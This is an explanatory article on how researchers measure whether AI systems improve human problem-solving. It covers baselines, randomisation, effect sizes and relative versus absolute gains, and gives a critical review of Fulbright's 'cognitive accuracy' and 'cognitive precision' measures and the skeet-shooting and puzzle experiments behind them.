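# Measuring how much an AI system improves human problem-solving: accuracy, precision and complementarity

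## What it means to compare a person alone with a person using AI

An AI system improves a person's problem-solving if the person does better with it than without it. Researchers call this human augmentation. They usually measure it by having people work on problems with and without the system and comparing the results. How large the improvement looks depends a good deal on the baseline they choose.

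*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. On high-school mathematics, online workers answering alone got 41% right. GPT-4o, a chatbot model OpenAI released in 2024, got 85% right when the researchers gave it the same questions directly. Workers who could consult GPT-4o got 70% or 73%, depending on whether they had to try each question alone first. Access to GPT-4o raised workers' scores by about 30 percentage points, but they still scored 12 to 15 points lower than the model did by itself.

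### The three conditions and the baseline

The experiment compares the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Each worker answered three questions unaided and nine with a chatbot, and earned ten cents for every correct answer. Workers could not copy and paste, so they had to put the problem to the chatbot in their own words. To test the AI alone, the researchers submitted the full text of every question 50 times and recorded how often the model chose the right option. All three conditions used the same questions, so the scores are directly comparable.

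| Subject and model | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics, GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 90–92% |
| High-school mathematics, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70–73% |
| College mathematics, GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 78–79% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama-3.1-8b | 79% | 49% | 72–74% |

Researchers compare the combination with a baseline, which can be the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. Beating the better of the two is called synergy, or complementarity, and is a stricter test than augmentation. In the mathematics and physics rows, the combination beats the person alone but scores below the AI alone. In the last row, the AI is Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model from Meta, and the person alone does better than the AI. The combination scored five to seven points below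 the person alone, although a gap of that size could be chance. In the table, only the combination with GPT-4o on moral scenarios beats both the person alone and the AI alone, and that lead could also be chance.

Most experiments cannot address the stricter question because they did not test the AI by itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers to collect 1,955 comparisons between people alone and people with generative AI. Only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone.

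Even where a baseline exists, it can depend on how the model is asked to answer. GPT-4o scored 85% when it could write out a free answer. When Chang and colleagues made it reply with a single letter, as many published leaderboards do, its score on the same high-school questions fell to about 50%. Compared with that lower score, the workers' 70% would look like a clear case of the combination beating both the person and the model alone, but it falls clearly short of 85%. The free-text figure seems fairer because it is closer to what a user would get by giving the model the question.

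The human baseline can shift in the same way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave several people each question from a mixed set covering general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. Individuals averaged 43.5%, and a majority vote among the people who saw each question reached 49.9%. A majority vote over repeated answers from the newer model GPT-5-mini reached 68.9%. The choice of questions matters too. On a subset where the model was least confident, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% after seeing the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, while the model alone scored 37.7%. People using the AI therefore scored higher than either did alone, but they beat the AI by only 0.6 percentage points, which is less than one of the 122 questions in the test.

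### Who gets the AI, and who is compared with whom

If people choose whether to use an AI system, those who choose it will differ from those who don't. They may be weaker at the task, keener, or more used to computers, and any of these could produce a difference in scores that has nothing to do with the AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure, so any difference in scores reflects the effect of the AI plus chance. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned the subject, the set of questions, the model, and whether a worker had to attempt each question before consulting the chatbot.

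A study can randomly assign only the people who agree to take part. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this limit when measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably made its estimate of the speedup too low, which is plausible if the people who refuse to work without a tool tend to be those who gain most from it.

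Researchers can also choose between comparing different people and comparing the same people under both conditions. In a between-subjects comparison, one group answers a question alone and another answers it with AI. Some of the difference in scores then reflects who landed in which group, and researchers need many participants to average this out. In a within-subjects comparison, each person answers both ways and serves as their own baseline, so differences in ability largely cancel. Researchers can also see how individual answers change, whereas comparing two separate groups shows only the net change. Among workers who tried a question alone before using the chatbot, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong.

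The drawback is that the first attempt may affect the second. Someone who has already struggled with a problem might ask the chatbot better questions, or might stick with a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues suspected this and tested both versions. In high-school mathematics with GPT-4o, accuracy with the chatbot was 70% when people went straight to it and 73% when they answered alone first, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

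A related problem arises when people alternate between working with and without help, because a week of using an algorithm's advice can change how a doctor works without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) compares trials that randomise people with trials that randomise each decision. Suppose a trial randomly shows the advice for half of each doctor's patients. If doctors gradually learn when to trust the algorithm, they get only about half the practice that full use would bring, so the trial understates the benefit of full use. If they instead tire of mistaken alerts and start to ignore a generally reliable algorithm, the trial overstates that benefit. Of the 274 randomised trials the paper reviews, only 51 dealt with this kind of carry-over.

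### Putting different tasks on one scale

A gain of 29 percentage points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a saving of six minutes on a report. To pool many experiments, researchers therefore convert each result to an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The spread is normally the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

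Take an invented example. Twenty people working alone average 60 points on a test, twenty others working with an AI average 66, and the standard deviation in each group is 12. The raw effect size is

$$\frac{66 - 60}{12} = 0.5.$$

Small samples tend to inflate this ratio. Hedges' g, the version that Vaccaro and colleagues use, corrects for this by shrinking it slightly. With 40 people in total, the correction factor is about 0.98, so g is 0.49. With five people in each group, the factor would be about 0.90, and g would be 0.45.

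Suppose a different task takes people 50 minutes on average alone and 44 minutes with AI, again with a standard deviation of 12. The calculation gives −0.5, but less time is better, so the researcher reverses the sign and gets 0.5, the same as in the first example. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.5 is "medium". If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it.

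Converting a gain to Hedges' g makes it depend on how much the test-takers' scores vary. Had the scores been more alike, with a standard deviation of 6, the same six-point gain would have given an effect of 1.0, even though the AI helped nobody any more than before. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common scale does not make them equally valuable in practice. Hedges' g is useful for asking whether help tends to raise performance across many tasks, but the original units are usually more informative for a decision about one task.

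### From intelligence amplification to the human/cog ensemble

People wanted to use machines to improve human thinking before any machine could do much thinking itself. In the 1950s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby wrote of "intelligence amplification", arguing that an artificial aid could in effect raise a person's intelligence by improving their ability to make appropriate selections repeatedly. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider described a symbiosis in which people and computers would depend on each other. The computer would mostly do the preparatory work, and the person would do the thinking that followed.

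Douglas Engelbart gave the idea more structure in 1962. His H-LAM/T framework treats the augmented human as one part of a system that also includes language, artifacts (physical tools), methodologies and training. The person carries out some processes, the artifact carries out others, and the two carry out the rest together. His research centre and other groups went on to develop the mouse and many other tools now common in offices.

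*Synthetic Expertise* (Fulbright and Walters, 2020) argues that the tools in all of these schemes made people more efficient but left them to do the real thinking. Ron Fulbright, an informatics researcher at the University of South Carolina Upstate, wanted a framework for machines that take over part of the thinking. He calls such a machine a "cog", short for cognitive system. A person and a cog working on a task together form a "human/cog ensemble". The framework keeps Engelbart's division between human, artifact and joint processes and adds an attempt to measure them.

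### Counting shares of the work, or comparing results

Fulbright's early approach was to ask how much of the thinking each party does. Fulbright (2018), in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, treats thinking as the transformation of information and defines the cognitive work in a process as

$$W = |\psi(S_{out}) - \psi(S_{in})| + \psi_{lost}.$$

Here ψ is structural complexity, a measure of how hard it is for a person to learn a concept from a given set of examples. The formula takes the change in complexity between the information that goes in and the information that comes out, and adds the complexity of any intermediate results thrown away en route. The total for the ensemble is the human's work plus the cog's, and the augmentation factor is the ratio between them:

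$$W^* = W_H + W_C, \qquad A^+ = \frac{W_C}{W_H}.$$

Suppose, with made-up values, that a person and a cog are tidying a body of case notes. The person reduces its complexity from 8 to 6 and discards rough work worth 1, so $W_H = 2 + 1 = 3$. The cog reduces it from 6 to 2 and discards intermediate results worth 2, so $W_C = 4 + 2 = 6$. The total work is 9, and the augmentation factor is $W_C / W_H = 2$. A person working alone has a factor of 0. The person does most of the work when the factor is below 1, and the cog does most of it when the factor is above 1. Fulbright and Walters illustrate a factor below 1 with someone who asks Apple's voice assistant Siri for the time in the middle of a task.

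This calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the tidied notes. Fulbright (2023), in *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles*, considers a human augmented when $W^* > W_H$. But if $W^*$ is the sum of the person's work and the cog's, the inequality holds whenever the cog does any work, even bad work. The ratio is also undefined when the person does no work, and it grows without limit as the person's share shrinks, so the most "augmented" people would be those who contribute almost nothing.

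Fulbright himself wrote in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (2019) that these metrics were interesting as concepts but "useless in a practical sense", because they depend on the fine structure of the information, which is difficult and perhaps impossible to measure. To apply the formula to a real person, an experimenter would need a complexity value for everything the person considered and dropped. Fulbright had also objected that the metrics cannot distinguish easy thinking from hard thinking or account for the value of information. For example, a set of pizza toppings and a set of data identifying a patient's cancer could have the same structure and so receive the same score.

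The alternative is to ignore who did what and look only at what came out. If $P$ is a person's performance alone and $P^*$ is the performance of the combination, augmentation means that $P^*$ is greater than $P$, and Fulbright and Walters express its size as a percentage change:

$$\Delta P = \frac{P^* - P}{P}.$$

In ChatBench, the high-school mathematics score rises from 41% to 70%, a gain of 29 points and a percentage change of 71%. The college mathematics score rises from 28% to 52%, which is a smaller gain of 24 points but a larger percentage change of 86%, because the starting score is lower. A percentage change therefore means little without the two scores. Fulbright proposed cognitive accuracy and cognitive precision as replacements for cognitive work. Both measure results, and he reports them as percentage changes.

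*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that comparing "human-only" and "human-and-AI" scores cannot show whether the AI added to the person's thinking or replaced it, a weakness that counting shares was meant to avoid. The paper proposes a modern form of share-counting that splits the information bearing on the outcome into parts found only in the human's contribution, only in the AI's, in both, and only when the two are taken together.

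In a pilot for ChatBench, Chang and colleagues found 66 cases in which a worker changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot. In 63 of them, the new answer was the one the chatbot had given. These workers did solve more problems with AI than without it, but most of the gain seems to have come from taking the chatbot's answer. The simplest way to check whether the person added anything is to compare their score using AI with the AI's score alone.

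## Cognitive accuracy and cognitive precision defined

Cognitive accuracy is the tendency to produce the desired answer, and cognitive precision is the tendency to produce only that answer. To apply Fulbright's measures, an experimenter collects answers, decides which kind to count as a hit, and counts the hits. This is straightforward for accuracy, but his papers use several different counts for precision, and the original one gives no information beyond the accuracy score.

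### A problem-solver as a random process

Fulbright models a problem-solver as what he calls a general information machine. Each of the machine's rules applies only with some probability, so the same input can lead to different outputs. This differs from a standard Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. Running a general information machine many times on the same problem produces a set of outputs, C.

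A completely random machine is equally likely to produce any output, so if there are eight possible outputs, each appears about one time in eight. A completely deterministic machine produces the same output every time. People fall between these extremes, giving some answers often and others rarely. Many of their answers are similar enough to group together. The experimenter picks one group as the target, and accuracy is the probability that an answer is in that group.

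Suppose an experimenter asks people how to make a noisy café quieter and collects 100 suggestions. Fifty concern the room (carpets, wall panels), 30 concern the customers' behaviour, and 20 concern the source of the noise (a quieter coffee grinder). If the experimenter chooses the last group as the target, accuracy is 20%.

The model doesn't exactly match an experiment like this in two ways. First, Fulbright describes the size of C as the number of different outputs, which would count a suggestion once however many people make it, but in his calculations he counts every answer, including duplicates. The formulas below do the same. Second, the model describes one problem-solver tackling the same problem many times, whereas an experimenter usually pools answers from many people, so a score of 20% could mean that each person put a fifth of their suggestions in the target, or that a fifth of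 the people put all of theirs there.

### Desired answers and correct answers

Fulbright states that the desired answer need not be the correct one. If you ask someone what matters in life, no answer is correct, but an experimenter can still pick one as the target and measure how often people give it. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, the obvious target is the correct option, and cognitive accuracy is then the percentage of correct answers. The ChatBench scores of 41% alone and 70% with GPT-4o are examples of cognitive accuracy. In the café example, the target depends on what the experimenter wants.

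The choice of target can reverse the result. Suppose people using an AI system make 35 suggestions about the room, 25 about customers and 40 about the source of the noise. Accuracy doubles from 20% to 40% if the target is the source, but falls from 50% to 35% if the target is the room. The experimenter therefore needs a reason from outside the data to prefer one target, such as evidence that ideas about that target work better.

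In the skeet-shooting experiment that introduced the measures, Fulbright chose one category of solution because he considered the others obvious, and he chose hints that would push students towards it. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that the hints steered the students, but not that the students solved the problem better.

Fulbright and Morrison (2024), in *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?*, judged answers against what an expert would produce. In one of their tasks, students advised an imaginary professor whether to retire at 67 or 70. The researchers checked whether the justification included the necessary financial analysis, regardless of which age the student recommended. A student could therefore give an "expert" answer while recommending the worse age. This may be reasonable for a question without an agreed answer, but it is closer to a quality grade than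 to accuracy in the everyday sense.

Laboratories have a related problem, because nobody has direct access to the true value of a quantity. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the standard ISO 5725, uses an "accepted reference value" in place of the true value. It can come from scientific theory, from the experimental work of a national or international organisation, or from a consensus among collaborating scientists. If none of these exists, laboratories can use the average of a specified population of measurements. Fulbright's definition has no comparable rule for choosing a target. An experimenter could make up for this by fixing the target before collecting any answers and explaining the choice.

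### Two gains from one number

Cognitive accuracy, $C_A$, is the share of answers that fall in the target. The remaining share is the miss rate:

$$C_A = \frac{\text{answers in the target}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = 1 - C_A.$$

If $C_A$ is the score without help and $C_A'$ is the score with help, the accuracy gain is the percentage change:

$$\text{accuracy gain} = \frac{C_A' - C_A}{C_A}.$$

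Fulbright gives no general formula for precision. In his worked figures, he calculates the percentage fall in the miss rate and calls this an increase in precision. In symbols, that is

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{(1 - C_A) - (1 - C_A')}{1 - C_A} = \frac{C_A' - C_A}{1 - C_A}.$$

In the café example, the AI system raises $C_A$ from 20% to 40%, so the accuracy gain is 20/20, or 100%. The miss rate falls from 80% to 60%, so the precision gain is 20/80, or 25%. It would be easy to report these as two findings, that the system doubled accuracy and also improved precision by a quarter. But both describe the same 20-point change. Dividing one gain by the other gives

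$$\frac{\text{precision gain}}{\text{accuracy gain}} = \frac{C_A}{1 - C_A}.$$

The ratio of the precision gain to the accuracy gain depends only on the unaided score. When people score 20% unaided, the precision gain is always a quarter of the accuracy gain. A rise to 30% is a 50% gain in accuracy and a 12.5% gain in precision, and a fall to 10% is a loss of the same sizes. The two gains are equal when the unaided score is 50%, and the precision gain is larger above that. They always have the same sign, so a system that improves accuracy also improves precision.

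Fulbright's best-known figures, a 74% gain in accuracy and a 27% gain in precision, follow this rule. The unaided score was 27%, so the ratio of the precision gain to the accuracy gain had to be 27/73, or about 0.37. Fulbright and Walters later described the figures as improvements in two cognitive capabilities, but the precision gain is not separate evidence because it follows from the accuracy gain and the unaided score.

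His verbal definitions could support two separate measures if the experimenter counted people as well as answers. Suppose ten people each make five suggestions about the café. Without help, 10 of the 50 suggestions fall in the target, all from the same four people. System A leads every person to make exactly one target suggestion, so the total is still 10, but the number of people who reach a desired answer rises from four to ten. System B leads the original four people to make only target suggestions and does nothing for the other six, so the total rises to 20 while the number of people who reach a desired answer stays at four.

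System A helps more people find a desired answer, and System B makes some people stick to desired answers. That seems to be roughly the distinction Fulbright intended. But under the miss-rate calculation, System A improves neither accuracy nor precision, and System B improves both.

### A tight cluster of wrong answers

Fulbright also illustrates the two measures with a diagram of dots around a target. Dots packed tightly inside the target represent high accuracy and high precision. Dots centred on the target but spread out represent high accuracy and low precision. A tight cluster away from the target represents low accuracy and high precision.

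The miss-rate formula gives a different result for that last case. Suppose the answer to a puzzle is 12. Without help, 100 people give answers scattered between 1 and 50, and five of them are right. They then consult a faulty AI system and all answer 21. According to the diagram, precision has risen from very low to perfect, but according to the formula it has fallen by about 5%, because the miss rate has risen from 95% to 100%. Precision as the formula measures it can't fall any further, because none of the answers is the desired one.

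Fulbright's written definition agrees with the formula. He defines precision as the propensity not to produce anything other than the desired result, and people who all answer 21 produce only undesired results. The diagram conflicts with both, but it is the part most readers will find familiar, so they could easily take a gain in cognitive precision to mean that people's answers became more alike.

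In the café example, the suggestions became less alike, yet the precision gain is still 25%. The chance that two suggestions drawn at random are of the same type fell from about 38% without help to about 35% with the AI system, because the suggestions were spread more evenly over the three types.

The diagram and the formula can also give different results for accuracy. Dots spread widely around the target count as accurate in the diagram if their average position is on the target, even if few of them hit it. $C_A$ counts only the hits, so it could be low for the same dots. When answers are types of suggestion, such as a carpet or a quieter coffee grinder, they have no average position because there is no midpoint between them.

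### Accuracy and precision in measurement science

The diagram makes more sense as a picture of measurement. Fulbright's 2023 paper cites ISO 5725 when introducing cognitive accuracy and cognitive precision. In that standard, accuracy means how close a result is to the true value. For a set of results, accuracy has two components, trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true value. Precision is how close independent results are to each other under stated conditions, and laboratories usually express it as a standard deviation.

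Suppose an object weighs 100 grams. Scale A gives readings of 104.9, 105.0 and 105.1 grams. Their average is 5 grams too high, but their standard deviation is only 0.1 grams, so the scale has poor trueness and good precision. Scale B gives readings of 95, 100 and 105 grams. Their average is exactly right, but their standard deviation is 5 grams, so the scale has good trueness and poor precision. Neither scale is very accurate in ISO's sense, which requires both trueness and precision.

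The diagram's "accuracy" is therefore closer to trueness. ISO notes that "accuracy" once had this narrower meaning, but the standard changed because many people took the word to cover the total error in a result, including random error.

Precision in ISO's sense does not depend on the true value. Someone could calculate the standard deviation of Scale A's readings without knowing what the object weighs, whereas calculating cognitive precision requires choosing a target first. The standard also covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a length, so it does not apply directly to right and wrong answers or to types of suggestion. For those, the nearest equivalent to ISO's precision is consistency, which is how alike repeated answers are, whether right or wrong, and which needs its own measures.

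### Precision in machine learning and medicine

In machine learning, precision is the share of a system's selected items that belong to the category it is looking for. Recall is the share of all items in that category that the system selects. If each café suggestion counts as an item people have selected, and the target counts as the category, precision is the number of suggestions in the target divided by the number of suggestions made. This is the formula for $C_A$, so a machine-learning engineer would use the word "precision" for what Fulbright calls cognitive accuracy.

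Fulbright's measures include nothing like recall. To calculate recall, the experimenter would need a list of all the possible target answers. If there are ten known ways to reduce the noise at its source and the group comes up with four, recall is 40%.

A similar difference arises when people can leave questions blank. Someone who answers four questions out of ten and gets all four right has a $C_A$ of 100% if we count only the answers given, but 40% if we divide by the number of questions. Someone who answers all ten and gets seven right has 70% either way. An AI system that makes people more cautious could raise one version of the score and lower the other, so an experimenter has to say which version they used.

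Doctors use another pair of measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, which is the same as recall, is the share of people with a disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a disease, and flags 80 of the diseased scans and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
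|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | 80 of 100 diseased scans flagged | 80% |
| Specificity | 810 of 900 healthy scans cleared | 90% |
| Machine-learning precision | 80 of 170 flagged scans diseased | 47% |
| $C_A$, with the right reading as the target | 890 of 1,000 scans read correctly | 89% |
| Miss rate | 110 of 1,000 scans read wrongly | 11% |

Machine-learning precision is low here because healthy scans far outnumber diseased ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 scans showed the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 7%. None of these figures measures precision in ISO's sense, which concerns whether the doctor would read the same scan the same way twice.

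In his 2023 paper, Fulbright treats sensitivity as cognitive accuracy and specificity as cognitive precision. One of his examples comes from a comparison of 58 dermatologists with a neural network built by Google. The dermatologists had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%, while the network had 95.0% and 82.5%. He calculates potential gains of 9.7% in accuracy and 15.7% in precision.

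Sensitivity and specificity are separate measures, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease and specificity only on people who don't. A doctor who flagged everyone as having the disease would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. But specificity is an odd choice for precision, since clearing a healthy person is also a correct and desired result. Fulbright first defines specificity in the usual way, but then describes it as a measure of negative results in people who have the disease. Those results are missed cases, and their share is 100% minus the sensitivity.

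Fulbright's arithmetic also differs from his original method. The 15.7% is the relative rise in correct negatives, whereas for the skeet-shooting problem he calculated the relative fall in errors. The false-alarm rate was 28.7% for the doctors and 17.5% for the network, so the original method would give a precision gain of 39%. Neither figure measures augmentation, because both compare doctors alone with the network alone. Fulbright only infers that the doctors would have done better with the network's help.

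### What the papers count as precision

Fulbright's papers therefore use the same name for at least three quantities:

| Task | Counted as accuracy | Counted as precision |
|---|---|---|
| Skeet-shooting problem | Share of solutions in the target category | Share of solutions outside it (lower is better) |
| Puzzles | Share of people who solve them | Average number of attempts per puzzle (lower is better) |
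| Medical diagnosis | Sensitivity | Specificity |

Precision is a restatement of accuracy only in the skeet-shooting problem. In the puzzle experiment, the number of attempts can change while the share of people who succeed stays the same. Fulbright compares repeated attempts to missing the bullseye several times before hitting it, and needing fewer attempts is an improvement. But the number also depends on how people work. Someone who checks an answer carefully before submitting it will need fewer attempts than someone who guesses quickly, even if both take equally long to solve the puzzle.

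The size of the gain also depends on how the experimenter expresses it. If an aid cuts the average from 20 attempts to 8, attempts fall by 60% and the success rate per attempt rises by 150%, from one in 20 to one in 8. It makes little sense to compare a precision gain from the puzzles with one from the skeet-shooting problem or a medical test.

### Relative gains and percentage points

Both gains in Fulbright's original method are relative, so they depend on the starting score, as the gains in the ChatBench mathematics results did. The starting score affects them most when it is very low or very high.

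| Score alone | Score with AI | Change in points | Accuracy gain | Precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 200% | 2% |
| 20% | 30% | 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1% | 50% |

In the first row, the AI system triples the score, but people get only two more answers right in every hundred. If they had started at zero, the accuracy gain would be undefined. The precision gain has the same problem when scores are close to perfect: in the last row it is 50%, although people get only one more answer right in every hundred.

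Which group seems to benefit more can also depend on the measure. Suppose the system raises novices from 20% to 30% correct and experts from 80% to 90%, a gain of ten percentage points for each group. The novices' accuracy gain is four times the experts', but their precision gain is only a quarter as large.

Relative gains are still in use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which examines how much AI systems increase people's ability to do harm, proposes dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it as the main measure. This ratio equals the accuracy gain plus one, so a gain of 200% becomes a ratio of 3. The paper argues that because the ratio has no units, it can be used to compare tasks scored in different ways, such as percentage correct, items per minute or a quality rating.

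A ratio removes the units, but it still depends on where the scale starts. On a quality scale from 1 to 7, an improvement from 2 to 4 doubles the score. If the scale is renumbered from 0 to 6, the same improvement goes from 1 to 3 and triples the score. The ratio is also very sensitive to low starting scores.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use large language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. On a virology test, novices averaged 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them. On a test about human pathogens, they averaged 10.4% without and 41.3% with. The models helped more with virology if improvement is measured as a ratio (5.4 times as high, against about 4 times for pathogens), but more with pathogens if it is measured in percentage points (31 points, against 23 for virology).

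The study reports that novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate overall, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The ratio of those two scores is only about 3.4. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which is what the accompanying confidence interval refers to. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so 5% is 5 to 95 and 17% is 17 to 83. Dividing the second by the first gives about 3.9 with these rounded scores. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the scores themselves, so readers who confuse the two will overestimate the improvement. The gain was about 12 percentage points, or roughly one more right answer for every eight questions.

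Medical statisticians have argued about the same choice for decades. In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps pointed out that one can describe a treatment's benefit as the absolute increase in survivors, the percentage increase in survivors or the percentage decrease in deaths. These measures often give very different sizes for the same benefit. If we replace survivors with right answers and deaths with wrong answers, the three measures become the change in percentage points, the accuracy gain and the precision gain.

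When a treatment is beneficial, Sheps preferred to measure the relative decrease in deaths because that number has a useful meaning. Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that if a vaccine never causes polio, the relative fall in cases is the share of would-be cases that the vaccine prevents. The relative rise in people without polio has no such interpretation. By the same reasoning, if an AI system never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the precision gain is the share of would-be wrong answers that it corrects. "Error reduction" would be a better name for this measure.

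The precision gain may also carry over better from one group to another. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) show in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that, under certain conditions, Sheps's preferred measure stays the same across groups with different starting risks. Suppose an AI system corrects half of all wrong answers and doesn't spoil any right ones. People who start at 20% reach 60%, and people who start at 80% reach 90%. The accuracy gains are 200% and 12.5%, but the precision gain is 50% for both groups.

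Real AI systems do spoil some right answers. If a system corrects a share $f$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, then

$$\text{precision gain} = f - s\,\frac{C_A}{1 - C_A}.$$

At the ChatBench rates of 54% of wrong answers corrected and 10% of right answers spoiled, a group that starts at 40% accuracy would have a precision gain of 47%. A group that starts at 85% would have a loss of about 3%, because it has so many right answers to spoil. The real rates would probably differ between such groups, but the precision gain is clearly not a fixed property of the AI system. When a system does more harm than good, Sheps's approach counts the share of successes lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of a quarter of the right answers.

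Physics teachers have used the precision-gain formula since the 1990s to measure how much students learn from a course. They call it the normalized gain, the rise in the average test score divided by the largest possible rise. Richard Hake, who introduced it, argued that it allowed a fair comparison between classes that started at different levels. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) tested this claim in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, using scores from 4,551 students in 89 American college courses. They compared the normalized gain with Cohen's d, an effect size like Hedges' g but without the correction for small samples, and concluded that the normalized gain favours groups with high starting scores.

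This could distort comparisons between groups of students. Nissen and colleagues report that an earlier study found that men learned more than women only when the researchers used the normalized gain. Cohen's d, like Hedges' g, depends on the spread of scores, so the disagreement doesn't by itself prove which measure is right. But it is a good reason not to rely on the precision gain alone when comparing novices with experts.

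The simplest remedy is to report both scores and the difference between them in percentage points. At every starting level, the difference is how many more right answers people give per hundred, and readers can work out either relative gain from the two scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices using language models with novices using the internet, reports both the difference in success rates and their ratio. The unaided score is still necessary because the room for improvement varies. For example, people who start at 95% can gain at most five points.

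## The experiments behind the two measures

Fulbright and his co-authors tested the two measures in three small studies. In the first two, people received written hints in place of help from an AI system. In the third, people used ChatGPT 3.5 and did no better on one task and slightly better on the other. Fulbright also applied the measures to two medical studies, but neither tested doctors using AI.

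### The skeet-shooting problem

In skeet shooting, people fire shotguns at clay discs thrown into the air. The broken discs litter the grass and block its sunlight and water. Fulbright gave 46 students ten minutes to write down as many solutions to this problem as they could. The students were taking a course on innovation at his university, 25 in one semester and 21 in the next, and he tested them on the first day so that the teaching could not affect their answers.

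One third of the students saw only the problem. Another third also saw five hints, and the rest saw those five plus five more. The hints came from I-TRIZ, an innovation method that draws general principles from millions of patents. The hints included "use a disposable object", "self-healing" and "transform a substance to a fluid state".

The students wrote down 128 ideas, but only 11 were distinct. Fulbright grouped the ideas by whether they concerned the field (such as covering it with a tarp), the discs (such as making them from biodegradable material or fertiliser) or the gun (such as replacing it with a laser). He chose ideas about the discs as the target.

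| Hints | Field | Discs | Gun or bullet | Reported accuracy gain | Reported precision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 27% | 12% | – | – |
| Five | 52% | 40% | 8% | 48% | 18% |
| Ten | 43% | 47% | 10% | 74% | 27% |

Each precision gain gives the same information as the accuracy gain beside it, so the study has one result for each set of hints. The share of ideas about the discs rose by 13 percentage points with five hints and by 20 with ten. A fall in the share of ideas about the field accounted for most of the rise.

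The hints could easily steer students to the discs, as Fulbright intended. One hint was "phase transformation", with freezing and melting as examples, which brings a reader close to the idea of discs made of ice. Hints about covering or cleaning things would probably have produced more ideas about the field, which would have lowered cognitive accuracy.

The study also can't show whether ten hints work better than five. The second five hints differed from the first five, and several were about liquids and mixtures, so the extra seven points could come from the content of the new hints or from the larger number of hints. Fulbright does not report whether he assigned students to the groups at random, or whether the person who sorted the ideas knew which group had written them.

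### How much of the rise could be chance

Fulbright gives no margin of error, and he does not report how many ideas each group produced. If each group produced a third of the total, or about 43 ideas, the standard error of the difference between no hints and ten hints is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{43} + \frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{43}} \approx 0.10.$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 20 percentage points. The rise with ten hints is 20 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 40 points. With five hints, it could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 33. Chance could easily produce the difference between five hints and ten.

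This calculation treats the 128 ideas as independent, but they came from only 46 people, who gave nearly three each. A student who thinks of a tarp may go on to think of a net, and the second idea then says little about the hints that the first did not. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of ideas per student and $\rho$ measures how alike one student's ideas are. Here $m$ is about 2.8. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a made-up but modest value, the margin of error grows from 20 points to about 23, and the range for ten hints includes a small fall. If every student stuck to one type of idea, $\rho$ would be 1 and the margin would be about 33 points.

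The error could also be smaller than the simple calculation suggests. A student who has already written down a tarp might deliberately look for something different, which would make $\rho$ negative. Fulbright could settle this with his original answer sheets, but his papers give only the totals. The hints probably did influence the students, since he designed them to. But 46 students are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, so the figure of 74% is much less exact than it looks.

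### Four puzzles and two kinds of hint

In *The Effect of Information Type on Human Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2023) compared two kinds of hint on four puzzles. His paper on human/cog ensembles describes the same experiment in more detail. Two of the puzzles used arithmetic, one used a number pattern, and one was a six-word message in cipher. He considered them simple enough for anyone with a grade-school education.

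One third of the participants got no hint. Another third got a rule for each puzzle, such as, for the cipher, that each number stands for a particular letter. The last third got an example of a completed puzzle. Everyone had up to an hour and had to solve each puzzle before moving on to the next. They were allowed up to 25 attempts, presumably for each puzzle. Fulbright counted anyone who had not solved all the puzzles within these limits as a failure.

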